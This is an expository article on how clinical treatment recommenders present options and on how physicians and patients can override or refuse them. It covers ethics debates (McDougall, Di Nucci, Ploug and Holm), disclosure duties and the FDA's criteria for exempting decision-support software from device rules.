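# Clinical treatment recommenders that offer several options and let physicians and patients decline

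## What treatment recommenders do and how people can decline their advice

A treatment recommender is software that suggests one or more treatments for a particular patient. It is one kind of clinical decision support, which also includes drug-interaction warnings and reminders for screening tests. Some recommenders apply the rules of a written guideline to the patient's record. Others use a statistical model trained on earlier patients' records to predict how the patient would fare under a given treatment.

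Whoever builds or buys a treatment recommender must make four decisions that affect the patient's freedom to choose: whether the screen shows one treatment or several, how it presents benefits and risks, whether the physician has the final say, and whether the patient can decline the advice or the use of AI altogether. Two standards for judging these decisions predate the software. Autonomy is a person's authority over what happens to their own body. Informed consent is a capable patient's voluntary agreement to treatment after learning its material risks and the reasonable alternatives. Under *2.1.1 Informed Consent* (2024), part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, physicians should explain the burdens, risks and expected benefits of every option, including no treatment. If a woman signs the form for a knee replacement without having heard of exercise therapy, her consent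 falls short of that standard.

### One patient, from record to decision

A hypothetical woman of 66 has advanced osteoarthritis in her right knee and looks after a disabled husband. Her choice of treatment is a preference-sensitive decision, which is a choice between reasonable treatments that depends on how the patient weighs their benefits and harms. A broken hip is the usual contrast, since nearly everyone agrees that a surgeon should repair it. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care* describes a Canadian study by Hawker and colleagues, which found that only 14% of people with knee pain whom physicians judged suitable for surgery wanted it.

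A real tool exists for this decision. Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, tested Joint Insights, a program from the company OM1, at a clinic in Austin, Texas. It is a patient decision aid, meaning a tool that sets out a decision and its options and helps patients clarify their values, and it has a predictive model inside. (The results of the trial belong with the other experiments.)

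The program uses the patient's age, sex, body mass index, smoking status, other illnesses, the X-ray grade of her arthritis, questionnaire scores for her knee and her mental health, and her emergency visits and hospital stays over the past year. These inputs leave out race and ethnicity, but Jayakumar and colleagues still list algorithmic bias among their concerns. The inputs also include nothing about her husband. The trial admitted only patients within the model's limits, which were an age of 45 to 89, a body mass index of 20 to 46, and a knee score of no more than 85 out of 100.

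The designer also decides which treatments to predict outcomes for and what counts as success. OM1's model was trained on data from more than 700,000 people, all of whom had a knee replacement, so it can estimate how our patient would do after surgery but not with exercise, injections or waiting. For those options she gets general text, which makes the comparison lopsided however good the surgery estimate is.

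In this model, "benefit" means that the knee score improves by at least the smallest amount patients would find worthwhile, and that stiffness, pain and quality of life improve too. "Risk" means that the knee stays the same or gets worse. The model separately estimates the chance of complications, which include joint infection within 90 days, a blood clot in the lung or death within 30 days, and pneumonia, sepsis or a heart attack within seven days. It does not predict whether a patient will be able to help her husband out of a chair.

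When one patient who benefited and one who did not are chosen at random, the model gives the higher estimate to the one who benefited about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For complications, the figure is 72%. These figures measure how well the model ranks patients, but they do not show that 80% of patients with an estimate of 80% go on to improve. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, make the general point that a score of 0.82 is not necessarily an 82% probability. The developers also have not put the model's construction and testing through formal peer review, a gap that Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge and call common among proprietary algorithms.

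To rank treatments, a recommender needs weights for the predicted outcomes, and no medical record contains them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surgery offers a 75% chance of worthwhile improvement and a 3% chance of a serious complication, while exercise offers a 35% chance of improvement and no such risk. If an improvement counts as 1 and a complication as −5, exercise scores 0.35 and surgery scores 0.75 − 5 × 0.03 = 0.60, minus a penalty for the weeks of recovery. A retired man with grown children at home might set that penalty at 0.10, which leaves surgery ahead at 0.50. Our patient, who would have to find someone to care for her husband, might set it at 0.40, which lowers surgery to 0.20 and puts exercise first, even though the predictions are the same. A recommender is value-flexible if its ranking can change in this way with the patient's values. One with fixed weights applies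 somebody else's values to her, usually without showing them.

In Joint Insights, the patient rates how much lasting pain relief she wants, how ready she is to take time off for recovery and how much surgical risk she accepts, each on a scale that runs from non-surgical to surgical management. Her answers appear in the report next to the predictions. Joint Insights does not compute a ranking, so she and her surgeon weigh the answers and predictions themselves.

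Whoever designs the screen has to choose which treatments to show and how to describe them. The option set, meaning the treatments shown for one decision, could be as short as "operate or wait". It could also follow the stepped care that guidelines recommend. *Development of Data-Driven Models for Just-in-Time Digital Self-Management Advice*, the protocol of a Dutch study, describes the steps as self-management and lifestyle advice, then guided exercise and dietary support, then surgery if those have not helped enough. Wording matters as much as length. Mandell (2026), in *Medical Treatment Decisions*, gives the example of a drug that causes bleeding in 2% of people where the older drug causes it in 1%. "Twice as much bleeding" and "one percentage point more" are both correct, but they leave very different impressions. NICE, the institute that writes guidelines for England's health service,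 advises clinicians to give absolute risks (the chance of an outcome in a stated group) over a defined period, to use the same denominator throughout, and to frame the risks both as success and as failure. The knee model's complication rate does not fit that advice well, because it adds up events counted over three different periods.

The physician and patient talk after the tool has produced its report. In an earlier trial of the same tool, Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, gave the report to the patient and surgeon at the same time, and both could read it before they met. A designer could as easily have sent it only to the surgeon. The aim of the meeting is shared decision-making, in which physician and patient compare the options and choose together, using the evidence and the patient's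 values. This involves more than informed consent, which the patient gives if the surgeon settles on a replacement, explains the risks and alternatives properly, and she agrees. They share the decision if, for example, her worry about her husband comes up and they postpone surgery until a relative can stay. The surgeon can still offer an opinion. As Mandell describes it, doctors make a recommendation and explain how it fits the person's goals.

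The last step is to make the decision and record it. The designer chooses whether the record can hold only a tick beside "accepted" or also the patient's reasons and a date for reviewing the decision.

### Four kinds of output

The same data and model can produce different messages. A **single directive** for our patient would read "refer for total knee replacement". A **ranked list** would put replacement first, exercise therapy second and an injection third. An **unranked comparison** would show the three side by side with their benefits and harms. For a **critique**, the surgeon would first enter a plan, and the software would then comment on it.

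The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) distinguishes a list of options and a prioritized list from a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". One of its examples of a prioritized list is a program that uses the type of arthritis in a patient's record to rank the available treatments. IBM's Watson for Oncology, the best-known recommender for cancer, also graded its options. Patient decision aids count as unranked comparisons because, by NICE's definition, they do not advise people to choose one option over another.

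Critique is probably the most familiar of the four to physicians. The FDA's examples include a warning that a patient with asthma should not have a certain type of beta-blocker, and a flag for low potassium when a physician orders the heart drug digoxin. For the knee patient, the surgeon might enter "replacement" and see a note that the patient's record shows no physiotherapy. Such a note would appear often in the Netherlands, where about 70% of patients see an orthopedic surgeon without having tried physiotherapy, according to *Development of Data-Driven Models for Just-in-Time Digital Self-Management Advice*.

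The kind of output matters partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The product was simulated and the task was reading images, so the figures do not apply to choosing treatments, but the direction of the effect is still a reason for caution about directives.

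Changing the format of the advice may only change the kind of error users make. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where the user fails to act because no prompt appeared. A ranked list is in effect a directive if the surgeon reads only the first option, and a surgeon using a critique system may mistake the absence of a warning for approval.

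### Who sees the output

Some recommenders are designed for clinicians and others for patients. A surgeon can check a prediction about a knee against the X-ray and the examination, which most patients can't do. The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a medical device, but it doesn't treat some software for professionals that way if, among other conditions, they can review the basis of the advice for themselves. Joint Insights is for both clinicians and patients, and its educational text is written at a twelve-year-old's reading level.

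When only clinicians see the software, patients may never learn that it played a part in their care. Patients now also arrive with treatment advice from a chatbot that the physician has not seen. Di Palma and colleagues suggest that clinicians treat this advice as part of the patient's history, ask what the patient found convincing or worrying in it, and check it against the clinical findings.

### Three ways to decline

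"Rejecting the AI's advice" can refer to at least three acts, done by different people and with different consequences.

An **override** is a physician's decision not to follow a recommendation. Suppose the report predicts a large benefit from surgery, but the surgeon examines the patient and finds that much of the pain comes from the hip. The model has no input for the hip, so the surgeon is right to set the prediction aside. But clinicians don't always override incorrect recommendations, even when they can. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot experiment, the participants, who were mostly nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

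Patients have the right to refuse a treatment, no matter who or what recommended it. The AMA's *1.1.3 Patient Rights* (2022) states that a patient with decision-making capacity may accept or refuse any recommended intervention. Our patient can believe every number in the report and still refuse because she cannot leave her husband for the weeks of recovery.

**Refusing AI involvement** is a patient's request that AI not be used in planning her care. She may want the operation and object only to a company's model processing her record. Di Palma and colleagues advise clinicians to find out whether a disagreement concerns facts, values, the use of data, distrust of automation or the lack of an option without AI, because each calls for a different response. Correcting a fact, for example, will not satisfy someone who objects to the data leaving the clinic. Ethicists disagree about whether patients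 have a right to this kind of refusal.

A system can allow one of these and block another. Suppose the clinic runs the model on every new referral overnight. In the morning, the surgeon can override the result and the patient can refuse surgery. This would usually be described as human control, even though the model has already processed the patient's data and the surgeon has already seen the estimate. To honor a refusal of AI, the clinic would have to ask patients before processing their data and keep another way of planning care. That looks feasible for knees, since patients outside the model's limits need advice too, and the control group in the Austin trial made their decisions with only the educational material and the surgeon's consultation.

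If an insurer pays for replacement surgery only when the predicted benefit is above a certain threshold, the patient can still refuse the operation, and perhaps can even reject the model's recommendation by paying for surgery herself. But the surgeon can no longer override a low score to get surgery covered for a patient with a good clinical case. Physicians' overrides do not always serve the patient's choice either. A surgeon who rejects a prediction that favors surgery may deny the patient the operation she wanted, since her right to refuse a physician's recommendation does not oblige anyone to operate.

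### What kinds of evidence bear on these choices

No single kind of study can settle how treatment recommenders should work. Di Palma and colleagues note that accuracy and error rates do not show whether a patient understood the options or influenced the plan. Ethical argument addresses what physicians and designers owe patients, and legal analysis covers what a jurisdiction already requires of them. Formal methods can prove that an algorithm returns a set of treatments with a stated property, provided its assumptions hold. Experiments are needed to establish cause and effect, such as whether changing a screen changes understanding or choice, though they often use invented cases. Tests of language models measure the quality of their advice on prepared questions. Only studies in working clinics show what happens to advice with real patients and short appointments. Surveys record what patients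 and clinicians say they want, which may differ from what they do when they can choose.

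## Ethical arguments: patient values, informed consent and refusing AI

In 2019 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a debate about whether treatment recommenders threaten patients' autonomy. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that they can, using IBM's Watson for Oncology as the example. Di Nucci argued in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that the danger was overstated. McDougall (2019) replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that she had not predicted a catastrophe, and repeated that such systems bring both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making.

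### The goal behind a ranking

Watson took the details of a cancer patient's case from the medical record, prompted the physician to check them, and sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). Physicians could look up side effects and supporting studies. But the order of the treatments depended on statistics for disease-free survival, according to a description by McDougall quoted in *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020).

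McDougall argues that nobody can rank treatments without a goal. Chemotherapy ranks above palliative care only by some measure, and in Watson that measure was survival. Choosing survival is a value judgment, since one patient with incurable cancer will want every possible month and another will accept fewer months to avoid the vomiting. Watson used the same goal for both, and nothing on the screen drew attention to it, so a physician and patient could take the green section for the medically correct answer. If this is right, the values of whoever set the goal displace the patient's, and medicine moves back towards paternalism, in which somebody else decides what is good for the patient. Doctors used to make that decision, but here it is part of the system's design, and the doctor and patient may not know about it.

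In the interviews for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, patients at increased risk regarded AI predictions and decisions as more objective than a doctor's, though they also wanted a doctor to judge whether the system was reliable. This fits McDougall's worry that people may mistake a ranking for a neutral answer, but interviews can't show how often patients go along with a ranking for this reason.

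The Watson example may be even stronger than McDougall made it. McDougall describes the goal as the longest life, but disease-free survival measures how long a patient lives without the cancer coming back. A treatment can delay recurrence without delaying death, and a patient might care a good deal which of the two the treatments in the green section are meant to delay.

McDougall proposed value-flexible design as the remedy. It goes further than value-sensitive design, an established method in which designers study the values of the people a technology affects and build with those values in mind. Value-sensitive design mostly looks for values a community shares, but two patients with the same tumor may have quite different priorities. Value-flexible design has a precedent in an urban planning simulation whose users were in open conflict. The simulation let each group state what mattered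 to it and judge the alternatives accordingly.

In the knee example, whether surgery or exercise ranked first depended on one invented number, the penalty for weeks of recovery. Real patients don't arrive with such a number, so the software would have to ask for it or guess it from their age, address and past appointments. If it guessed, the ranking would change from patient to patient without anyone having spoken to them, so a recommender could be value-flexible and still leave the patient out of the decision. Di Palma and colleagues describe a review of 67 studies on AI that measures or predicts patients' values, in which few of the systems helped patients think about their own priorities. They argue that a predicted preference should prompt a question to the patient and should not settle the decision while the patient can speak.

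Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, look for a way to measure Watson's effect on autonomy. They distinguish decisional autonomy, which is about how a person reaches a decision, from practical autonomy, which is about whether the person can act on it. The way Watson presents its results may affect decisional autonomy, and the way it produces its knowledge may affect practical autonomy. They borrow their test, value-congruence, from research on patient decision aids. It checks whether the treatment a patient ends up with matches what the patient says matters.

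The test can expose a recommender that sends everybody to surgery regardless of their priorities. But a surgeon who never asked the knee patient anything and happened to guess right would also score perfectly. Researchers would therefore also need to check whether she knew she had a choice and took part in making it.

### Can the physician supply the values?

McDougall argues that the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, and that a patient who can only react to a finished list has a smaller part in the decision. McDougall anticipated and rejected the objection that the patient's values can be considered later, when physician and patient discuss the software's list.

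Di Nucci answers that giving advice and making a decision are different tasks. Respect for autonomy requires that patients take part in the decision, but not in producing the evidence-based advice that comes before it. Doctors have always given advice that patients then react to, and have always been able to frame it badly, so Di Nucci sees no reason to worry about this only when a machine does it.

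That is a fair point against anyone who compares software with an ideal physician, but a surgeon who recommends an operation can change the advice after hearing about the patient's husband. If the software has no input for him, its list stays the same, and the surgeon has to redo the comparison without the software's help. According to *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, the doctor must then see how the patient's condition leads to the possible treatments, have reason to trust the evidence, understand the benefits, harms and trade-offs, and explain them clearly enough for the patient to take part in the decision. This is feasible if the screen shows separate predictions for pain relief, complications and recovery, but not if it shows only an overall score, because the surgeon can't tell how much of the score came from outcomes this patient cares little about.

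Treatment recommenders may lead to what Gerdes (2025) calls double paternalism. The physician and the patient both formally make a decision, but the physician follows a recommendation without understanding it, and the patient follows the physician.

The line between advice and decision also depends on how physicians use the system. Di Nucci drew it sharply in 2019, but a year later Di Nucci and colleagues described a continuum. Watson supports a decision partly by proposing an answer, so an oncologist can rely on it very little or almost entirely. Di Nucci and colleagues also distinguish strategic delegation, where a hospital hands over a task because the machine does it better, from economic delegation, where it does so to save time or money. In the second case, an oncologist who no longer has to search the literature might spend the time asking about the patient's values, but the hospital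 might use it for more appointments instead.

Di Nucci made two other objections. The first is that Watson uses machine learning and should not be called AI. This does not affect McDougall's argument, because any ranking of treatments, even one in a printed table, needs a goal. The second is that machine learning is particularly well suited to accounting for individual differences, so one version of one product is a poor basis for a general warning. McDougall could accept nearly all of this, because value-flexible design depends on that capability.

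However, Di Nucci ends by worrying that building patients' views into the calculation might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. Opacity is a real risk if the software combines predictions and values into one score. The risk is smaller if the screen shows them separately, so that a surgeon can see that exercise ranked first because the patient set a high penalty on recovery, and can adjust the penalty to see how the ranking changes. Ranking treatments by survival isn't purely medical either, because it assumes that survival matters most.

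### How a list of options can still steer

A patient who is shown several treatments knows she has a choice, but she may not make it freely. A screen of knee treatments could steer her in four ways while still offering more than one option and stating nothing false. It could list replacement first, in bold type. It could offer replacement or an injection and leave out exercise. It could open with the referral for surgery already ticked, so that she has to undo it. Or it could give the percentage of patients who improve after surgery (75%) but the percentage who don't improve with exercise (65%).

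Omitting a treatment damages consent more than emphasizing or preselecting one, because a patient can discount bold type or untick a box but can't ask about a treatment she has never heard of. How strongly order, defaults and wording influence patients is an empirical question.

Steering can also begin before the interface is designed. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* gives the example of a physician who uncritically accepts the predictions of a system that suggests care pathways from data on hospital costs. The patient keeps the final authority, but hospital costs have already influenced what she is told. Language models make this easier, since a prompt written from an insurer's point of view may favor different outcomes from one written for the patient, even when the clinical facts are the same. Di Palma and colleagues therefore want people to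 be able to challenge a system's objective as well as its result.

Designers cannot entirely avoid influencing the choice, because some option has to come first in the list. A reasonable test is whether the clinic could justify to the patient why it arranged the list as it did. It could defend putting the least invasive treatment first, but not putting surgery first to fill its operating rooms.

Trying to remove all influence would also deprive patients of help with the decision. A woman in pain, with twenty minutes and no medical training, may get little from a perfectly balanced table, because she must still do the hardest part, deciding how much a 3% risk of a serious complication should count against years of better walking. A recommendation gives her something definite to accept or argue with. Some patients want one, and a capable patient who asks "What would you do?" is exercising her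 autonomy. The cardiac patients in the interview study saw the doctor as a sparring partner for working out whether and how a treatment would fit into their lives, and a doctor needs opinions to fill that role.

McDougall considered software that gives a single recommendation more worrying than software that ranks options. However, the argument about hidden goals rules out only recommendations that don't state their goal. "If lasting pain relief matters most and you can arrange help at home, have the operation; otherwise try exercise first" is clear advice, and the patient can see which part depends on her. Asking about her priorities before showing her any advice would also help, since an authoritative answer may influence what she then says she wants.

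### Autonomy in relationships

The discussion so far has mostly been about the patient as an individual with a set of preferences. Relational accounts of autonomy hold that people form their values, and become able to act on them, through relationships with family, carers and professionals. Those relationships can give a person more or less control over her life.

On such an account, the knee patient's worry about her husband does not interfere with her choice, because looking after him is one of the things she values. But the account also gives a reason to question the high penalty she puts on weeks of recovery. She may have set it so high because she assumes nobody else would help, or because her children have made clear that they won't. A value-flexible program would accept that penalty, rank exercise first and count as respectful. A nurse who asked whether a relative or a respite service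 could step in for a while might find that the patient lowers the penalty and wants the operation after all. Value-flexibility therefore requires more than a slider, because it depends on a conversation with the patient about where her values come from.

Di Palma and colleagues extend the point to the organization, since a clinician can't question the software's output if the hospital provides neither the time nor the information to do so. They describe patient, clinician and software as a triad in which the software shapes what both people see but is not a moral partner. They also suggest involving family members or other trusted people as much as the patient wishes. Their framework is a proposal drawn from the literature, which one author coded alone, and they say it needs testing with patients and clinics.

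### The right to refuse AI involvement

Some patients object to the software itself, however well it handles their values. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have defended a right to withdraw from AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. Their 2023 paper, *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, restates this as a right to insist that physicians alone make the diagnosis and the plan, but not to demand that the clinic use no AI equipment at all.

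One of their grounds is that planning by software might crowd out the physician's part in helping patients form preferences and act on them. This is close to the relational view of autonomy. It is a reason for refusal where the software takes over the planning, but a much weaker one where a surgeon consults a prediction and still has the full conversation with the patient.

Another ground for refusal is that AI systems can be biased and opaque. Ploug and Holm cite a widely used algorithm that helped select patients for extra care. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%. Physicians can also be biased and can't always explain their hunches, so the strength of this ground depends on the tool and the patient. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) point out that someone from a group poorly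 represented in a model's training or validation data may have good reason to doubt that it works for people like them. Their paper is about large language models, but the reasoning applies to any model trained on patient records.

Ploug and Holm's remaining ground for a right to refuse AI is concern about its effects on health care and society. A patient might fear, for example, that physicians will lose their skills. By 2023 they considered this the best justification, because the right protects the patient as a citizen who can act on her political concerns. An advantage of this justification is that it doesn't depend on the software being bad. But they require the concerns to be rational and to meet the standard of public reason, meaning roughly that citizens with other religions and outlooks could recognize them as reasons.

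The condition is awkward in a clinic because someone would have to decide whether a patient's objection is rational enough, which could mean judging her ideology or religion. Physicians don't make that judgment when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. The right could instead rest on social pluralism or individual autonomy, so that the patient doesn't need a good reason. It would then need other limits. It could plausibly give way if it would make a physician cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, if honoring it costs too much, or if doing so deprives other patients of adequate care. This seems the better basis because a clinic can at least estimate costs and consequences, whereas it can't judge a patient's motives.

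Patients have a weaker claim to refuse AI than to refuse an operation. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* notes that patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but it is less clear that they can refuse to have AI analyze a tissue slide. Laboratories have traditionally decided how to process samples. Temsah and colleagues similarly distinguish patients' strong claims over their bodies, health information and care decisions from their less certain claims over the aids a clinician uses to think. A focus group participant in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether surgeons need permission for each type of suture.

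The suture comparison works for a spelling checker but not for a treatment recommender, because a suture doesn't help decide whether to operate. Temsah and colleagues prefer to compare AI with a trainee who takes part in surgery. The trainee is not a separate treatment, but patients have a recognized interest in knowing who meaningfully participates in their care.

### A second opinion, perhaps from another machine

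Three years after their case for refusing AI appeared in print, Ploug and Holm argued for a right to a second opinion, which they consider more effective. They reason that people have a right to protect themselves against harm, and that AI will inevitably cause some through inaccuracy and bias. Patients who refuse AI avoid those harms but lose the benefits, and refusing does nothing to correct the error. As the benefits grow, patients will be tempted to waive the right to refuse. A second opinion lets them keep the benefits and check the result. Ploug and Holm find no compelling reason against a right to one, so they conclude that patients should have it and that the health system should mainly bear the duty to arrange it. They write chiefly about diagnosis but think most or all of the argument applies to treatment planning.

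Physicians also make mistakes, but proponents give reasons for granting this right specifically for AI. One reason is that automation bias and the loss of skills make it unlikely that a physician will always check the software independently. Another is that a model that no longer changes gives the same output whenever it receives the same data, so running it again reproduces any error. A physician may spot a mistake when a patient asks them to think again.

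The second opinion must therefore come from an independent source. Ploug and Holm make the unusual suggestion that this could be another AI system. If AI comes to outperform physicians, a second system might be more accurate and cheaper than a busy specialist, but a physician might explain more and inspire more trust. They think offering patients the choice can balance these concerns, though they allow that the evidence may one day favor AI alone.

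They acknowledge that what counts as independent is unsettled. Two companies might have trained their models on similar records with similar gaps, and the models' agreement would then be weak evidence that they are right. The proposal also suits diagnosis better than preference-sensitive treatment decisions. A second system may catch a tumor that the first one missed. But two recommenders that both rank treatments by survival can agree and still be wrong for a patient who would rather avoid chemotherapy. To address the problem McDougall raised, that patient needs an opinion based on a different goal.

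The proposal helps where it would be hardest to let patients refuse AI. Ploug and Holm also defend a right to be offered AI advice that no physician can explain, if it is likely to give better results. A patient would then be entitled to the software, an independent check on it and a plan made without it. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* describes a later commentary, co-written by Ploug and Holm, that keeps both the second opinion and the right to give or withdraw consent.

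### What refusal costs, and who pays

If the AI really is better than the physician, a capable patient who refuses it accepts a higher risk of a poor result, as she might by refusing an effective drug. Respect for autonomy allows that choice. The clinic should tell her plainly what she gives up, using evidence about this tool and patients like her, and shouldn't exaggerate to change her mind. Her autonomy doesn't oblige the physician to harm her unnecessarily, so the physician need not agree if planning care without the AI would fall below an acceptable standard.

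The burdens that a refusal places on others are harder to justify. Temsah and colleagues distinguish a patient's request to keep her data out of an AI system from a request for a separate way of planning her care. The first mainly asks the clinic to refrain from something and can carry substantial weight, above all where privacy or a consequential automated decision is at stake. The second requires staff, time and equipment, and they see no unlimited duty to keep a complete parallel service running. They propose something close to reasonable accommodation, in which the clinic finds out exactly what the patient objects to, works out which uses of AI it can safely avoid, explains the alternatives and any delay, and records what both sides agreed. A refusal should not lead the clinic to coerce the patient or reduce care that would otherwise be appropriate.

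A patient's request that clinicians not use AI is hard to honor when the software is embedded in the record system. The same language model may write the notes, search the literature, sort patients by risk and draft treatment options. Switching off the drafting is easier than removing the model from a system that every department uses, which may be impossible to do for one patient. If a clinic can't remove it, promising to do so misleads her.

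Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that a right to refuse AI is meaningful only if the patient can get a clinically reasonable alternative without it, and wants clinics to provide one where law and clinical circumstances allow. A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* said that without an equally available alternative, no one can really use this right.

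The two positions conflict only when no alternative to AI exists. Temsah and colleagues would then have the clinic explain its limits honestly, while by Yu's standard the patient would have a right to refuse AI in name only. Both seem correct, and together they suggest that the important decision comes earlier, when a hospital buys the system and can still keep a route without AI at modest cost. If the deskilling that Ploug and Holm fear takes place, the hospital's physicians may be unable to plan care unaided ten years later. An alternative would then be expensive enough to give the hospital a reason not to offer one, and patients could lose the right without anyone having decided to abolish it.

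How far a hospital should preserve an alternative without AI depends on the decision. For the knee, an alternative is easy to provide. For a rare cancer with dozens of possible drug combinations, a small hospital may have no specialist who could match the software, and referral elsewhere may be the only reasonable offer. In an emergency, there may be no time to ask. Yu warns against concluding that safety then automatically overrides autonomy, and prefers exceptions that depend on the risk. Children and patients who are unconscious or delirious need other people to choose for them, and those people may disagree. An adolescent may be comfortable with AI when the parents are not, and Yu leaves open who should then decide.

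### When consent to treatment requires disclosure

A patient can't refuse AI, or seek a second opinion about it, if she doesn't know the clinic used it. But physicians have long used other decision support that affects treatment, usually without discussing it with patients. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, list automatic readers of electrocardiograms, rule-based risk scores and summaries from the reference service UpToDate. This raises the question of whether AI should be treated differently.

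The phrase "consent for medical AI" is ambiguous. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, distinguishes three issues the phrase can cover: consent to the treatment, whether AI's role in producing the advice is material to that consent, and the lawful use of personal data. The knee patient can validly agree to an operation even if her data was shared improperly, and her signature on a data form doesn't show that she understood the operation.

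Several authors hold that physicians should discuss some uses of AI with patients when discussing treatment. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, names three risks that physicians must disclose in certain circumstances: cyberattacks, systematic bias, and a mismatch between the AI's implicit assumptions and the patient's own situation. A physician who does not disclose them may invalidate the patient's consent or breach a more general duty to warn. The mismatch matters most for a treatment recommender. If its ranking assumes that a patient can rest for weeks after surgery, and she can't, she needs to know the assumption to understand the advice.

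Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects a general duty to disclose and finds the arguments for it from risk, patients' rights, materiality and autonomy unconvincing. Disclosure might even harm patients by helping those responsible avoid accountability when they apply a system badly, for example if a hospital points to the disclosure form and says that the patient knew.

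Hatherley also wrote the doctoral thesis *Data over dialogue* (2025), which argues that clinicians must disclose their use of machine learning for treatment recommendations because such systems threaten patients' autonomous choices and shared decision-making. The thesis also cites safety, privacy and patients' ability to exercise Ploug and Holm's right to refuse. If the 2024 argument covers every clinical use, the two conclusions conflict over treatment recommenders. But someone who rejects a duty to disclose all medical machine learning can still accept a duty to disclose software that recommends treatments to physicians.

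Much of the wider disagreement over disclosure also arises because people have different tools in mind. Opponents tend to think of background tools, while supporters tend to think of systems that change the advice. They also expect different effects. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues caution that telling patients about every tool is impractical and may overwhelm them and erode trust. Patients are divided too. One in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared the physician with a plumber whose tools are nobody else's concern, while another wanted to know that AI had influenced the physician's opinion.

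Di Palma and colleagues offer the most practical standard, which treats AI's influence as material when a clinician uses the output as a reason to select, exclude or prioritize an option, or to decide how urgent care or follow-up is. By that standard, clinicians seeking consent don't need to mention a program that corrects the spelling in a letter. They nearly always need to mention a ranked list, or a list that omits a treatment because a model predicted a poor result. They would also need to mention a traditional risk score if it decided the recommendation, which suggests that the current silence about such scores has been a mistake and is a poor precedent for AI. Each country's legal requirements are a separate matter.

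A useful disclosure can be short. The surgeon might tell the knee patient, "A computer program estimated how likely the operation is to help. It can't make the same estimate for exercise, and it doesn't take account of your husband." She would learn more from this than from a notice that the clinic uses AI. She would need somewhat more information to contest the advice or ask for a second opinion. For that, Ploug and Holm would have the clinic tell her how the system uses data, how it may be biased, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between it and the staff.

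## What the law says about options, oversight and consent

The law on treatment recommenders comes from several fields that developed separately. Device law applies to the company that sells the software, consent law to the physician who uses it, and data protection law to the clinic that holds the patient's record. Malpractice law determines who pays when a patient is harmed. Of these, only US device law has directly addressed whether software should offer one treatment or several.

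### The US exemption for decision support

In 2016 Congress took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software outside the definition can go on sale without FDA review. To qualify, it must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
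2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A knee recommender for surgeons could meet the first criterion if a radiologist graded the X-ray and the software used only the grade, since FDA counts a radiologist's report as medical information. If the software analyzed the X-ray itself, it would be a device, even if its advice were cautious. A company can still sell software that fails a criterion if it meets the requirements for devices, which may include FDA clearance or approval before sale.

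### From a list of options to a single recommendation

The dispute about options concerns the third criterion. In guidance from September 2022, FDA accepted software that lists treatments, ranked or unranked, but not software that gives only one, reasoning that a single answer may make automation bias more likely. FDA also counted a risk score as a single output, so software that only estimated a patient's chance of a disease would have failed the criterion.

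Lawyers for the industry objected that Congress had not required software to offer several options. The law firm King & Spalding argued in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, an October 2022 client alert, that the statute requires only that software support or provide recommendations, and it suggested that companies sue. Another firm, Covington, argued in *Unpacking FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) that FDA was inconsistent in listing drug-interaction alerts as exempt, since they generally give one specific output. MedTech Dive reported that an industry coalition petitioned FDA to allow a single recommendation, while two developers, the Mayo Clinic and the software company Bayesian Health, found the new clarity helpful.

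The most practical objection is that some patients have only one suitable treatment. Covington later said that developers seemed to need to list more than one option even for these patients. A second option added only to satisfy the rule gives the patient no real choice, and physicians may learn to skip the rest of the list.

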